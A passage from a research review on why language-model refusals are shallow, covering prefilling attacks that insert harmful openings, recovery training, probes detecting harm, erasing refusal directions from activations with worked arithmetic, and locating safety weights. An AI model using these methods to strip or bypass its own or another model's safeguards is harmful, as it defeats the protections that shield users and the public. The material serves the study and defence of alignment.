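In supervised fine-tuning, the loss gradient on the correct token's logit has magnitude 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. The magnitude is 0.95 for the first token of a refusal if its probability is 0.05, and 0.01 for a later token if its probability is 0.99.

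The assumption is much stronger than what Lyu and colleagues measured. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions but then levelled off at around 0.5. They say this supports a "soft" version of the assumption and point out that many wordings of the same idea share the probability, but the proof needs the strict version. The squared sensitivity in step 1 cannot exceed 0.25 for any set of probabilities, so a limit of 2ε is uninformative unless the next token has a probability above 0.875. At a probability of 0.5, the push on a later token is still 0.5, and a refusal can have hundreds of later tokens.

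An informal version of the argument is still plausible despite this objection. If the base model is unsure only about how to word the rest of a refusal, training on later tokens will teach it wording and not whether to refuse. The theorem doesn't prove this. It also assumes training steps small enough that the weights can't move far in total. Lyu and colleagues assume that training fixes the first few tokens, and they don't cover RLHF.

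If the researchers are right that a model tends to continue whatever is under way, harmful text should redirect it at any point in an answer. They tested this by cutting off refusals at random positions, adding a short harmful passage and letting the model continue. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B went on to produce harmful answers more than 75% of the time, and a passage of ten tokens could be enough. Later text can therefore override a refusal at the start of an answer.

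Lyu and colleagues also gave Llama-2-7B-Chat three kinds of further training. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers when the researchers placed 25 or 100 harmful tokens at the start of the answer or within a refusal.

| Further training | Start, 25 tokens | Start, 100 tokens | Within refusal, 25 tokens | Within refusal, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3 | 84.3 | 76.6 | 85.8 |
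| Recovery from harmful openings | 3.8 | 20.9 | 18.4 | 34.3 |
| Recovery from passages within refusals | 6.5 | 21.2 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

More training on ordinary refusals left the model highly vulnerable. Training it to recover from harmful openings only partly carried over to passages in the middle of a refusal. These results support the claim that the range of situations in training matters more than the number of refusals, and they are better evidence for it than the theorem is.

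Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) offer a more general explanation in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*. They argue that next-token training gives early tokens a stronger training signal than later ones, whatever the method, because early tokens depend on less preceding text and influence everything that follows.

This claim is hard to accept as stated, because the same weights and the same number of layers compute the predictions at every position. Supervised training also supplies the correct earlier tokens when the model predicts a later one. Recovery training uses the same kind of loss and does change later predictions, so the weakness must depend on what the training examples contain, not on next-token training itself.

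In the paper's measurements of Llama-3.1-8B, the divergence between the aligned and base models on harmful requests fell from about 1.8 nats at the start to about 0.5 within 20 tokens. That is a clear decline, but 0.5 nats is well above zero.

Bach and colleagues also counted "base-favoured" tokens, to which the base model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does. With harmful requests and harmful openings, the count fell from about 45 per position at the start to 35 later. With harmless requests, it fell from 30 to 25. They interpret these tokens as signs of unfinished safety training, but the most common ones were an end-of-text marker, brackets and line breaks. Some tokens must be base-favoured wherever two models differ, because each model's probabilities add up to 1. The decline on harmless requests suggests that part of the pattern comes from chat training in general.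 The comparison also used a base model from Llama 3.1 and an aligned model from Llama 3, so some differences may come from the mismatch in versions.

An intervention by Bach and colleagues gives stronger evidence. They began a response from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with four harmful tokens. As the model continued, they lowered the scores of tokens that the base model favoured more, in proportion to the difference. Harmful continuations fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, while the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 68.0 to 66.8. The method exaggerates existing differences between the aligned and base models, so it would not have helped if training had changed nothing after the opening. Safety training therefore seems to have affected later tokens, but too weakly to change most answers.

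They then trained models to suppress these tokens permanently. In the conference version of the paper, *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, this lowered the success rate of prefilling on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 23.0% to 0.5%. Recovery examples alone lowered it to 0.8%, so the more elaborate method added little on this test.

### A signal of harm later in the answer

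*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that a model still detects the harm when it continues a harmful answer.

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues first tested much longer harmful openings, of up to thousands of tokens, written by a GPT model they had trained to be harmful. On AdvBench, 25 tokens were enough to cut the refusal rates of several open models from nearly 100% to below 10%. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted longer, but its refusal rate fell below 25% after 100 tokens. A version of Gemma-2-9B with recovery training still refused 47% to 61% of requests after 500 harmful tokens, depending on the test set, compared with 0% to 1.3% for the original. Recovery training therefore works well beyond the start of a response, although its effect weakens with distance. The researchers counted a refusal only if a stock phrase appeared in the next 50 tokens, so they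 may have missed refusals worded differently.

The researchers then interrupted harmful answers by reinserting the template markers that normally open the assistant's turn. Many models promptly refused. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate returned to over 95%, even after 500 harmful tokens.

The model's activations at the reinserted markers suggest why. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues trained a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of these activations, to tell harmful conversations from harmless ones. This probe was correct more than 99.5% of the time in every model family tested. Probes on the last ordinary token of the answer were clearly less accurate. In Llama-3.1-8B, the activations for harmful and harmless conversations overlapped at the start of the answer and separated as the answer continued.

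The signal is clearer later in the answer partly because more harmful text has accumulated by then. The probe could also have learned differences in style, because the harmful and harmless conversations came from separate datasets. But style is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the same probe detected nearly all harmful answers in four other test sets, up to 2,500 tokens in, and flagged almost nothing in tests of maths, coding and general knowledge.

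These models evidently continued harmful answers while their activations still carried information about the harm. "Shallow" here means that this information has little effect on what the model writes. The effect of the markers fits the original account well, because they create what looks like the start of a new answer, where training taught the model to refuse. Other researchers have used the methods described in the next section to study the signals at these markers before any answer begins.

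### Moving the decision to a later token

If a short stretch of text controls the rest of the answer, developers could choose what that text contains. *SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B to write an assessment of the user's intent, then a one-word decision to comply or refuse, then the reply. The training conversations spread a harmful request over several messages that each looked innocent. In one version, the reward depended only on whether the final decision matched the known nature of the conversation and whether a reply followed.

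On five tests with such conversations, the average share of safe replies rose from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen. The new format accounted for part of this, since adding the instructions without training raised the share to 66.3% for Llama and 71.8% for Qwen. Over-refusal also increased, from 10.0% to 20.4% of XSTest's safe questions for Llama and from 7.2% to 26.4% for Qwen.

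Ma and colleagues gave the models with and without this training the same instructions and measured how much they diverged. The divergence grew over the first part of the text, peaked near where the decision usually comes, and then faded. They conclude that training moved its effect from the refusal opening to the assessment and decision. But they measured the divergence along replies that the original model had written without the new format, which contain no assessment or decision, and they took the decision's position from other text. The peak is therefore in roughly the right place, but it isn't a measurement of divergence at an actual decision token.

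Their interventions are more convincing. In 104 test conversations, they overwrote the decision and let the model write the reply. When they forced a decision to refuse, even the untrained models always replied safely, much as the Llama-2 base model did after a written apology. When they forced a decision to comply, the untrained models' safety fell sharply, but the trained models stayed far safer than the untrained ones. Training had therefore changed the replies as well as the decision, even though the reward checked only the decision.

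Ma and colleagues also forced a decision to refuse and then supplied the beginning of a harmful reply. The untrained models lost most of their safety after a few tokens. The trained Llama model lost safety gradually, but the trained Qwen model did only slightly better than its untrained version as the harmful text grew longer. Training can therefore change where the outcome is settled without giving a model much ability to return to refusing later.

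### The effect of opening tokens in a base model

A base model may already have seen many refusals in pretraining, although comparisons with aligned models treat it as having no safety training. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, tested this with Olmo-3-7B, an open model whose training data are public. They gave the base version each XSTest question eight times and supplied different openings. A classifier judged refusal and harmfulness separately.

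| Opening | Refusals of unsafe questions | Refusals of safe questions | Harmful answers to unsafe questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3 | 5.5 | 27.3 |
| An apology | 99.4 | 89.1 | 0.1 |
| "Okay" after a space | 38.2 | 9.2 | 42.5 |
| "Okay" after a full stop and blank line | 81.9 | 4.2 | 0.2 |

The base model refused more than half of the unsafe questions even without a supplied opening. When given an apology as the opening, it refused nearly everything, including a question about stopping a computer program. A fixed opening alone therefore produces indiscriminate refusals, so safety training has to teach a model when to use the opening as well as how to write it. The earlier Llama-2 and Gemma experiment couldn't show this because it used only harmful requests.

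The two versions of "Okay" had opposite effects. When the word followed a blank line, the model reasoned about the question before answering, and it refused most unsafe questions and very few safe ones. When it followed a space, the model tended to answer straight away. Wang and colleagues link this to the training data, where "Okay" opens 83% of the artificial examples of step-by-step reasoning used late in pretraining. To test whether such associations cause the effect, they replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a sample of that data and retrained the model. When they then opened its answers with "Chicken" after a blank line, its accuracy on a maths test was 37.2%, compared with 2.4% without the replacement. This is good evidence that openings get their effects from the training data, but the experiment measured maths accuracy, not refusal.

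The safer result from "Okay" also doesn't generalise well. In two Qwen3 base models, apologies had much the same effect as in Olmo, but "Okay" after a blank line made the models refuse fewer unsafe questions.

Training without a safety objective can also concentrate its changes in the first few tokens, as in shallow alignment. Wang and colleagues compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning to answer maths problems correctly. Along the trained models' own answers, the two versions' predictions differed most within the first two tokens and only slightly afterwards. Training raised the probability that Olmo would begin with "Okay" from 0.14 to 0.65. Starting the base model's answers with "Okay" raised its accuracy on one benchmark from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the trained version.

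Reinforcement learning can therefore produce a peak at the start outside safety training too, whenever the base model already has a useful behaviour and some openings reliably lead to it. The peak may be harmless in maths, where the model usually writes its own opening, but it matters more in safety because an adversary may supply the opening or prompt the model to use a different one.

### Whether reasoning models are still shallow

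Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before their answer. In many of them, that reasoning might determine the refusal hundreds of tokens before "I cannot" appears, so the first tokens of the answer would only express it. *SHALLOWDEFEND* achieves something similar with an explicit label, and Olmo behaved similarly when its opening led it to reason about the question first.

The available tests suggest that reasoning models released in 2025 still struggled to turn back once a harmful answer was under way. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, OpenAI's gpt-oss was among the models that refused less than 10% of the time after 25 harmful tokens. A small reasoning model from DeepSeek also continued harmful answers. Reinserting the template markers helped it less than it helped better-aligned models, although the probe still detected the harm almost every time. Because the harmful text was already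 in the answer, these tests don't measure how often a model's own reasoning would have prevented it.

Per-token divergence is harder to interpret for reasoning models. Ma and colleagues turned off Qwen3's reasoning when they measured divergence, so that they could compare every model on a direct reply. Including the reasoning would have meant choosing which model's reasoning to use. A base model might rarely write anything like Qwen3's reasoning, so a high divergence could reflect style more than safety.

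None of these studies tests a model released in 2026, so they can't show whether the newest reasoning models are shallow in this sense. A fair test would insert harmful text at several points in both the reasoning and the answer and measure how often the model returned to a safe response after each. It would also include harmless requests, because otherwise a model that abandoned every answer partway through would be rated safe.

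## Measuring and altering internal activations

When researchers reinserted template markers partway through a harmful answer, many models refused, and a linear probe could detect the harm from the activations at those markers. Because a probe only reads activations, researchers test whether those activations cause the refusal by erasing a direction from the residual stream, adding one, or copying activations from one run into another. Most of the evidence comes from open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters.

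### Finding and erasing a direction

Arditi and colleagues looked for a refusal direction by taking the average residual stream for harmful requests, μ, and subtracting the average for harmless ones, ν:

r = μ − ν

They did this separately for each layer and for each template token between the request and the answer. Real residual streams have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If μ is (4, 5) and ν is (1, 1), then r is (3, 4). Dividing r by its length, 5, gives the unit direction r̂ = (0.6, 0.8).

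To erase this direction from an activation x, the program computes

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

r̂ · x is the component of x along the direction, found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If x is (5, 0), the component is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 3. The program subtracts 3 × (0.6, 0.8), or (1.8, 2.4), which leaves (3.2, −2.4). The component is now 0.6 × 3.2 − 0.8 × 2.4 = 0. This operation, called projecting out the direction, leaves everything perpendicular to the direction unchanged. Adding r to x instead gives (8, 4) and raises the component from 3 to 8.

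In this example, the average component along the direction is 6.4 for harmful requests and 1.4 for harmless ones. Erasing the direction sets both to zero, so a harmful request ends up below the typical harmless value instead of matching it.

For each of 13 chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, Arditi and colleagues tested all the candidate directions on another 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. They kept the direction that best stopped refusals when erased and caused them when added, while otherwise changing the model's behaviour little. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all new harmful requests. Erasing the chosen direction sharply reduced these refusals, and adding it at a single layer caused refusals of new harmless requests.

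The direction seems fairly specific to refusal. In the largest model of each family, erasing it changed scores on tests of knowledge, science and maths by at most 1.5 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues suggest that its questions about misinformation and stereotypes are close to topics that models refuse to discuss.

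One of the paper's results counts against the claim that the direction is necessary for refusal. With the direction erased, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 79.9% of 159 harmful requests without a system prompt, but to only 22.6% with its default system prompt. For the 70B model, the figures were 62.9% and 4.4%. If every refusal depended on this direction, the system prompt should have made little difference. Some of the responses not counted as harmful may not have been refusals, but Llama-2 probably had another way to refuse when the system prompt included safety instructions. The system prompt had no comparable effect on Qwen models.

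Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what the direction means. They call it a refusal direction because of its effect, but it could represent harm or danger. The word scores described earlier, which measure movement along a direction of this kind, have the same ambiguity. The selection procedure also kept only the best candidate for each model, so it couldn't show whether other directions would work too.

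### Refusal cones and independent directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for other directions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. They started with a random vector and adjusted it step by step so that erasing it would make the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones, and adding it would make the model refuse harmless requests. Erasing the resulting directions had fewer side effects than erasing those found by averaging, and lowered TruthfulQA scores by about 40% less on average.

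Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for sets of perpendicular vectors b₁, …, bₙ for which every mixture λ₁b₁ + … + λₙbₙ also controlled refusal, as long as no λ was negative. The set of all these mixtures is a cone. With b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), the cone is the upper right quarter of the plane, which includes (0.6, 0.8) but not (−0.6, 0.8). They found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, and checked each cone by sampling 256 directions from it. The least effective samples had less effect on refusal as the number of dimensions grew, particularly in small models.

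A cone contains infinitely many refusal directions, but they could all act on the same mechanism. Even perpendicular directions may not be independent. Erasing (1, 0) from an activation leaves its component along (0, 1) unchanged at that layer, but a later layer might compute the second component from the first. For example, if it sets the second to twice the first, erasing the first also reduces the second to zero. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction perpendicular to the one obtained by averaging, and erasing either direction weakened the other in later layers.

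They therefore proposed a stricter test. Two directions are "representationally independent" if erasing either one doesn't change how closely the activations align with the other at any layer. They measured alignment by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. When they added this requirement to the search, they found several directions that barely affected one another and still controlled refusal, though each additional direction tended to be less effective.

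In Gemma 2 2B, erasing more of these independent directions together produced more harmful answers, and erasing four or more produced more than erasing the direction found by averaging. Erasing several averaged directions from different layers did not produce a similar increase. This suggests that the averaged directions are versions of one signal, while the independent ones affect different parts of the process.

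These results are good evidence that refusal doesn't depend on a single direction, but weaker evidence about how many mechanisms a model ordinarily uses. The search selected directions that were independent at the last token of harmful requests, and they might interact elsewhere. Wollschläger and colleagues also trained every direction towards the same target answers, which they acknowledge may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

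### Different reasons for refusing

Models decline requests for reasons other than harm, such as missing information or a task they can't do. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated a direction for each of 11 categories, including hate speech, incomplete questions and harmless requests that models wrongly refuse. In Gemma-2-9B, the directions for two categories typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were almost perpendicular.

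Adding any of the 11 directions nevertheless had nearly the same effect. As the researchers added more of a direction, the model refused more harmful requests and more harmless ones, in much the same proportion for each direction. The overlap between directions may explain part of this. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, moving an activation 10 units along one also moves it 5 units along the other. A large enough push along almost any of these directions would therefore also move the activation substantially along any component they share.

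Joad and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks an activation down into a small number of features. They found that many features were active across different kinds of refusal, while others were specific to one kind and affected its style.

Erasing a direction revealed differences between types of refusal that adding one had not. When Joad and colleagues erased the direction for safety refusals, the models almost stopped refusing harmful requests but still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests in categories such as incomplete questions and tasks beyond their abilities. Refusals in those categories evidently depend on more than that direction.

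*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) separates the refusal features in Gemma-2-9B into two groups. Amplifying one, the content group, produced refusals that mentioned unsafe content, while amplifying the other produced a more general deflection. The model could have two detectors that feed one shared refusal mechanism, or two separate mechanisms. Removing each group at different layers supported separate mechanisms, with the clearest separation at layer 20. Removing the content group at layer 31 also changed the wording, from statements like "I cannot provide instructions" to impersonal warnings about danger. Late layers therefore seem to influence how the model phrases a refusal as well as whether it refuses. The shared features that Joad and colleagues found don't rule out separate mechanisms, since two mechanisms can share some features.

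### Separate signals for harm and refusal

A direction calculated from harmful and harmless requests mixes harmfulness with refusal, because models usually refuse the harmful requests and answer the others. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tried to separate the two signals in three chat models. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request with activations at the last template token before the answer. Attention gives both positions access to the whole request.

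The first experiment removed the template tokens that normally follow the request. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests from AdvBench that each model refused.

| Model | With the closing template tokens | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 100.0 | 85.3 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 96.0 | 58.9 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 98.0 | 81.3 |

The models still refused most requests without these tokens, so refusal doesn't depend on them entirely. Refusals may have declined because the model prepares them at these tokens. But the tokens also mark where the user's message ends and the assistant's reply should begin. Removing them makes the input unlike the conversations used in safety training, which could also explain the decline.

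To find out what the activations represent at each position, Zhao and colleagues used requests that the models had handled wrongly. They first calculated two averages at every layer, one for harmful requests that the model refused and one for harmless requests that it answered. Then they looked at harmful requests that it answered and harmless ones that it refused. Each request got the score

s = cos(h, μ_refused harmful) − cos(h, μ_answered harmless)

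where h is the request's activation and each μ is one of the averages. A positive score means that the request is closer to the refused harmful ones. If the activations represent harm, a harmful request should score above zero even when the model answers it. If they represent refusal, it should score below zero.

At the last token of the request, the average scores grouped requests by whether they were harmful. Harmful requests that the model answered were closer to the other harmful requests, and harmless requests that it refused were closer to the other harmless requests. At the last template token, the pattern reversed, and the scores grouped requests by whether the model refused them. In Llama-2, this reversal appeared only in the later layers.

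The averages hide some failures. Zhao and colleagues also used the harm score, averaged over layers, to classify individual requests. Of the harmful requests that the model had answered, the score correctly classified 93.9% in Llama-2 but only 59.3% in Llama-3 and 54.6% in Qwen2. The harm signal seems to have been weak or absent for many of these requests in the two newer models. The score worked better on harmless requests that the models had refused, correctly classifying between 78.5% and 100% of them. These requests came from XSTest, whose questions are written to sound dangerous, so the signal can't just be a response to alarming words. It might partly reflect how the requests are phrased, since XSTest contains questions and AdvBench contains commands.

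Zhao and colleagues then calculated a harm direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction at the end of the template. The two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama-2, but adding either one could make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama-3, adding the harm direction at its most effective layer raised the refusal rate to 94%, and adding the refusal direction raised it to 100%. The harm direction was much less effective in the other two models.

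This experiment couldn't distinguish the directions, because both led to refusal. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a task in which recognising harm should lead to an affirmative answer. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. The table summarises the usual effects in Qwen2.

| Request | Change to the activations | Answer before | Answer after |
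|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Add the harm direction | No | Certainly |
| Harmless | Add the refusal direction | No | No |
| Harmful | Subtract the harm direction | Certainly | No |
| Harmful | Subtract the refusal direction | Certainly | Certainly |

Unlike the refusal direction, the harm direction changed the model's answer about harm. Subtracting the refusal direction from harmless requests tended to produce "Certainly", even though that was the wrong answer. The refusal direction seems to affect whether a reply sounds negative or affirmative more than how the model assesses the request.

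The harm direction made models refuse ordinary harmless requests. A general push towards affirmative words would do the opposite, although it could also produce "Certainly". The two experiments together are therefore much stronger evidence than either alone. They show that the directions have different effects, but not that one of them is the model's belief about harm.

This distinction helps explain why models sometimes fail to refuse harmful requests. With some adversarial suffixes and prompt templates, the refusal signal was weak but the harm signal remained. With persuasive rewording, the harm signal sometimes disappeared too. The first kind of failure matches the multilingual results described earlier, in which models represented harm but didn't refuse.

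When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 harmful examples, the models began to comply with new harmful requests, but their harm and refusal signals changed little. A strong refusal signal at the template is therefore not always enough to make a model refuse, perhaps because fine-tuning changes how later computation uses the signal.

### Patching one layer at a time

Steering by adding or subtracting a direction often creates activations that the model would never produce. Activation patching reduces this problem by inserting activations from a real run. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, researchers ran a model on a harmful and a harmless prompt, then reran the harmful prompt, replacing one layer's residual stream with the one from the harmless run. They measured the gap between the scores of the most likely refusal token and the most likely compliance token, and rescaled the change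 in this gap so that 0 means the patch had no effect and 1 means it fully reproduced the harmless run's behaviour. If the refusal token leads by 6 in the harmful run, trails by 4 in the harmless run and leads by 1 after the patch, the effect is (6 − 1)/(6 + 4) = 0.5.

Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment is Localized*, patched activations between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a 16-layer model, instead of between two prompts. Chaudhury gave both models 80 prompts, each with a reply people had preferred and one they had rejected. Inserting the tuned model's activations at one layer of the base model made the preferred replies more probable relative to the rejected ones. The effect was concentrated around layer 8, and Chaudhury concluded that alignment is localised in the middle layers.

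The evidence for this conclusion is limited. The pairs tested helpfulness as well as harmlessness, so they are weak evidence about refusal. A statistical analysis singled out layer 8, but the coefficient was negative, so larger differences between the models at that layer predicted smaller gains. Four components of the activations reproduced nearly the whole effect, but the paper gives their share of the variance as about 15% in the text and 98.6% in a table.

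The small effect in late layers is also hard to explain. If a patch replaces the whole residual stream at every token, patching the last layer should make the base model behave almost exactly like the tuned one. A larger effect at layer 8 would then mean that the mixture of the two models favoured the preferred replies more than the tuned model did, which might be a side effect of combining them.

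An informal 2026 replication of the work by Arditi and colleagues seems to suggest the opposite. A researcher calculated a separate refusal direction for each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Erasing each layer's direction stopped refusals for 97 of 100 harmful requests, according to a keyword count. When the researcher left layer 12 unchanged, the number was 98, even though that layer had the largest effect when directions were erased one layer at a time. The researcher concluded that no single layer is necessary for refusal.

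This experiment shows only that the erasure doesn't have to include layer 12. The residual stream carries whatever remains of the direction after layer 12 to layer 13, where the next erasure removes it. To show that refusal doesn't depend on layer 12, a researcher would have to erase the direction at that layer alone and find that the model still refuses.

Even so, one layer can be sufficient while refusal is redundant across layers. Imagine a model in which each of the nine layers from 8 to 16 adds one unit to the refusal component when a request is harmful. The model refuses if the total reaches five. These experiments would give the following results:

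- Adding five units at layer 12 makes the model refuse a harmless request, so an intervention at one layer is sufficient.
- Copying the residual stream after layer 12 from a harmful run into a harmless one also causes a refusal, because it brings the five units from layers 8 to 12.
- Deleting only layer 12's own contribution leaves eight units, so the model still refuses and that contribution isn't necessary.
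- Erasing the component after every layer leaves nothing, so the model complies.

The second experiment would make layer 12 look like the source of refusal, although that layer added only one of the five units. Chaudhury's patches have the same ambiguity, because the activations at layer 8 contain the results of all the earlier layers. A large effect shows that the relevant information is present by that layer and that later layers can use it, but not that the layer produced it.

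Tests on smaller components also suggest that refusal is spread out. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) describes patching individual attention heads in a Llama model, using pairs of prompts in which the model refused only one. Patching even the most effective heads reversed only 3 of 49 wrong refusals, and all the reversals came from patches in late layers. This doesn't show that the heads play no part in refusal, because other heads may compensate when one is patched. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) reports redundancy among neurons too, since sets of neurons that barely overlap can each install refusal.

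### Recognising harm before settling on refusal

The middle layers might have such large effects because they lie between the layers that detect harm and those that select a reply. COAI Research's *How Models Say No* (2026) traces this process through the 24 layers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a mixture-of-experts model. The feed-forward part of each layer contains many small networks and uses only some of them for each token.

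A probe could distinguish harmful from benign content with 91% accuracy by layer 7, but the refusal decision didn't settle until around layer 20. Steering was most effective between layers 12 and 17, where it could cause or suppress refusals, and had no effect at the final layer. In this model, a single direction at one layer controlled refusal almost as well as a more complex intervention did.

COAI Research calls the distance between layers 7 and 20 the "knowing-acting gap". The probe shows that information about harm was available at layer 7, but not that the model was using it, so the name overstates the evidence. A probe can also learn other differences between the harmful and benign prompts, such as vocabulary.

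Altering activations provides better evidence that the model uses a harm signal. COAI Research identified features that were active only on harmful prompts. Removing them eliminated refusals, but adding them to benign prompts had no effect, even at high strength. The features were therefore necessary for refusal but not sufficient. Refusal may also require a second condition that the benign prompts didn't meet, which could be another feature of the request or something that later layers compute.

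This appears to conflict with the results of Zhao and colleagues, whose harm direction caused refusals when they added it. But that direction was an average over everything that differed between harmful and harmless requests, so it could have included both conditions. The models also differ, and the harm direction was fairly weak in Qwen2 and Llama-2.

The chat template made steering much less effective in gpt-oss-20b. Researchers who experiment without the template could therefore overestimate how easily a direction controls the model in normal use.

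### What steering cannot establish

In *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether turning refusal off and on requires similar changes, as it should if refusal works like a switch. They used two-option multiple-choice questions. One prompt told the model to answer, and another of the same length told it to refuse to reveal the answer. Because the prompts matched token for token, the researchers could copy activations from either prompt to the other.

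In Qwen2.5-7B, copying the activations at one token position from the answering run into the refusing run produced the correct answer every time. Copying them from the refusing run into the answering run reduced correct answers to 50% but never produced an explicit refusal. When Liu and colleagues copied the last three positions at layer 16, correct answers fell to zero and explicit refusals rose to 84%. Suppressing an answer and writing a refusal therefore seem to be separate steps.

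When the second prompt told the model to give the wrong option instead of refusing, copying a single position worked in both directions, so the asymmetry was not a general effect of overriding an instruction. Refusing to answer a harmless question differs from refusing a harmful request, but a similar asymmetry appeared in a further test on ordinary harmful prompts.

The experiment also shows why probes and directions can mislead. A linear probe recovered the hidden answer perfectly from activations in runs where the model never gave it. A direction can also describe the difference between two states very well without giving researchers control over which one the model enters. One direction accounted for 84% to 89% of the squared size of the differences between answering and refusing activations at the three layers measured, but adding or removing it barely changed behaviour in the 14- and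 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5.

Even when steering changes behaviour, it may not show how the model normally reaches a decision. Arditi and colleagues calculated their direction at template tokens but added it at every token position, including those in the request. They erased it by setting its component to zero, which may be far from its usual value for a harmless request. These interventions show that later computation responds to the direction, but not that ordinary refusals depend on it to the same extent, because a large change to the activations can produce the same output through a process the model doesn't normally use. This is a practical concern because the 11 directions that Joad and colleagues tested had similar effects.

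Zhao and colleagues found that, without steering, activations for new requests had an average cosine similarity of 0.57 with the refusal direction when the model refused and −0.14 when it complied. This correlation, together with the effect of steering, makes it more likely that the model ordinarily uses the direction.

Wollschläger and colleagues tested whether input text alone, with no direct change to the activations, could alter one of their independent directions. An automated search found suffixes that weakened the direction, and 36% of these attempts led to harmful answers. But the search also optimized for compliance, so the suffixes may have worked partly by other means. Such strings hardly ever occur in ordinary requests, either.

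Researchers also can't tell what safety training changed by studying a direction only in the finished chat model. The base model might already have distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, and training might only have connected that distinction to refusal. To check this, researchers need to measure and alter the same activations before and after training.

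## Locating safety behaviour in the weights

Safety training changes only a model's weights, so any difference in how the aligned model and its predecessor process the same text must come from those changes. Researchers have therefore looked for a safety region, a subset of the weights responsible for the model's safety behaviour. If a small, stable region exists, developers could protect it during further training, and its size would help explain why safety behaviour is so easy to remove.

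Some studies select single weights and others whole layers. Many select neurons in the feed-forward part of each layer, which in most current models computes

MLP(x) = W_down ( σ(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x )

Here x is the input from the residual stream, each W is a matrix of weights, σ is a simple nonlinear function, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each entry of the vector in brackets is one neuron's activation. The neuron multiplies its activation by its column of W_down and adds the result to the residual stream. If the activation is 5 and the column is (0.2, −0.1), the neuron adds (1, −0.5).

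### Scoring individual weights

Researchers can find a safety region using methods from pruning, which deletes unimportant weights to make a model smaller. They give the model harmful requests paired with refusals and estimate how much each weight matters. The SNIP score, |w · ∂L/∂w|, approximates how much the loss L would change if the weight w were set to zero. The loss falls as the refusals become more probable, and ∂L/∂w is its gradient with respect to the weight. A weight of 0.4 with a gradient of 0.5 scores 0.2, while a weight of 2 with a gradient of 0.01 scores 0.02. Another score, Wanda, multiplies the size of the weight by the typical size of its input to estimate the change in the layer's output. The top-scoring weights in each matrix, perhaps 1% or 3% of them, form the safety region.

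Many of these weights would matter for any text, because a model has to understand a request before it can refuse it for the right reason. Researchers therefore repeat the scoring with harmless instructions and exclude the weights that also score highly on those.

In 2024, Boyi Wei and colleagues used scores of this kind to estimate that about 3% of a model's weights are critical to safety, according to *Localizing Safety Alignment* (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026). Wei's team also found that safety and general ability were easier to separate in the MLP weights than in attention. The 3% figure depends partly on the cut-off the researchers chose. They also initially selected the same share of weights from every matrix, so that step can't show that safety is concentrated at a particular depth.

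Li and Kim (2026), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, pruned larger units and concluded that 1.3% to 1.4% of them serve safety alone. Other units contributed to both safety and general ability, and at least 20% seemed to contribute to neither. When Li and Kim trained only these redundant units of LLaMA-7B on safety examples, the model learned to behave safely with almost no loss of ability. This suggests that developers can train safety behaviour into whatever weights they allow to change, so the location of a safety region may reflect the training recipe more than any natural place for safety in the network.

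### Neurons that behave differently after alignment

Weight scores need only the aligned model. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, instead compared models before and after safety training. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B to follow instructions, then aligned each with DPO on pairs of more and less harmful replies. Each neuron's change score was

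s = √( mean of (a_before − a_after)² )

where a_before and a_after are the neuron's activations in the two models on the same text, and the mean covers every token of the answers. If the activations differ by 0, 1, 1 and 2 over four tokens, the score is √(6/4), or about 1.22.

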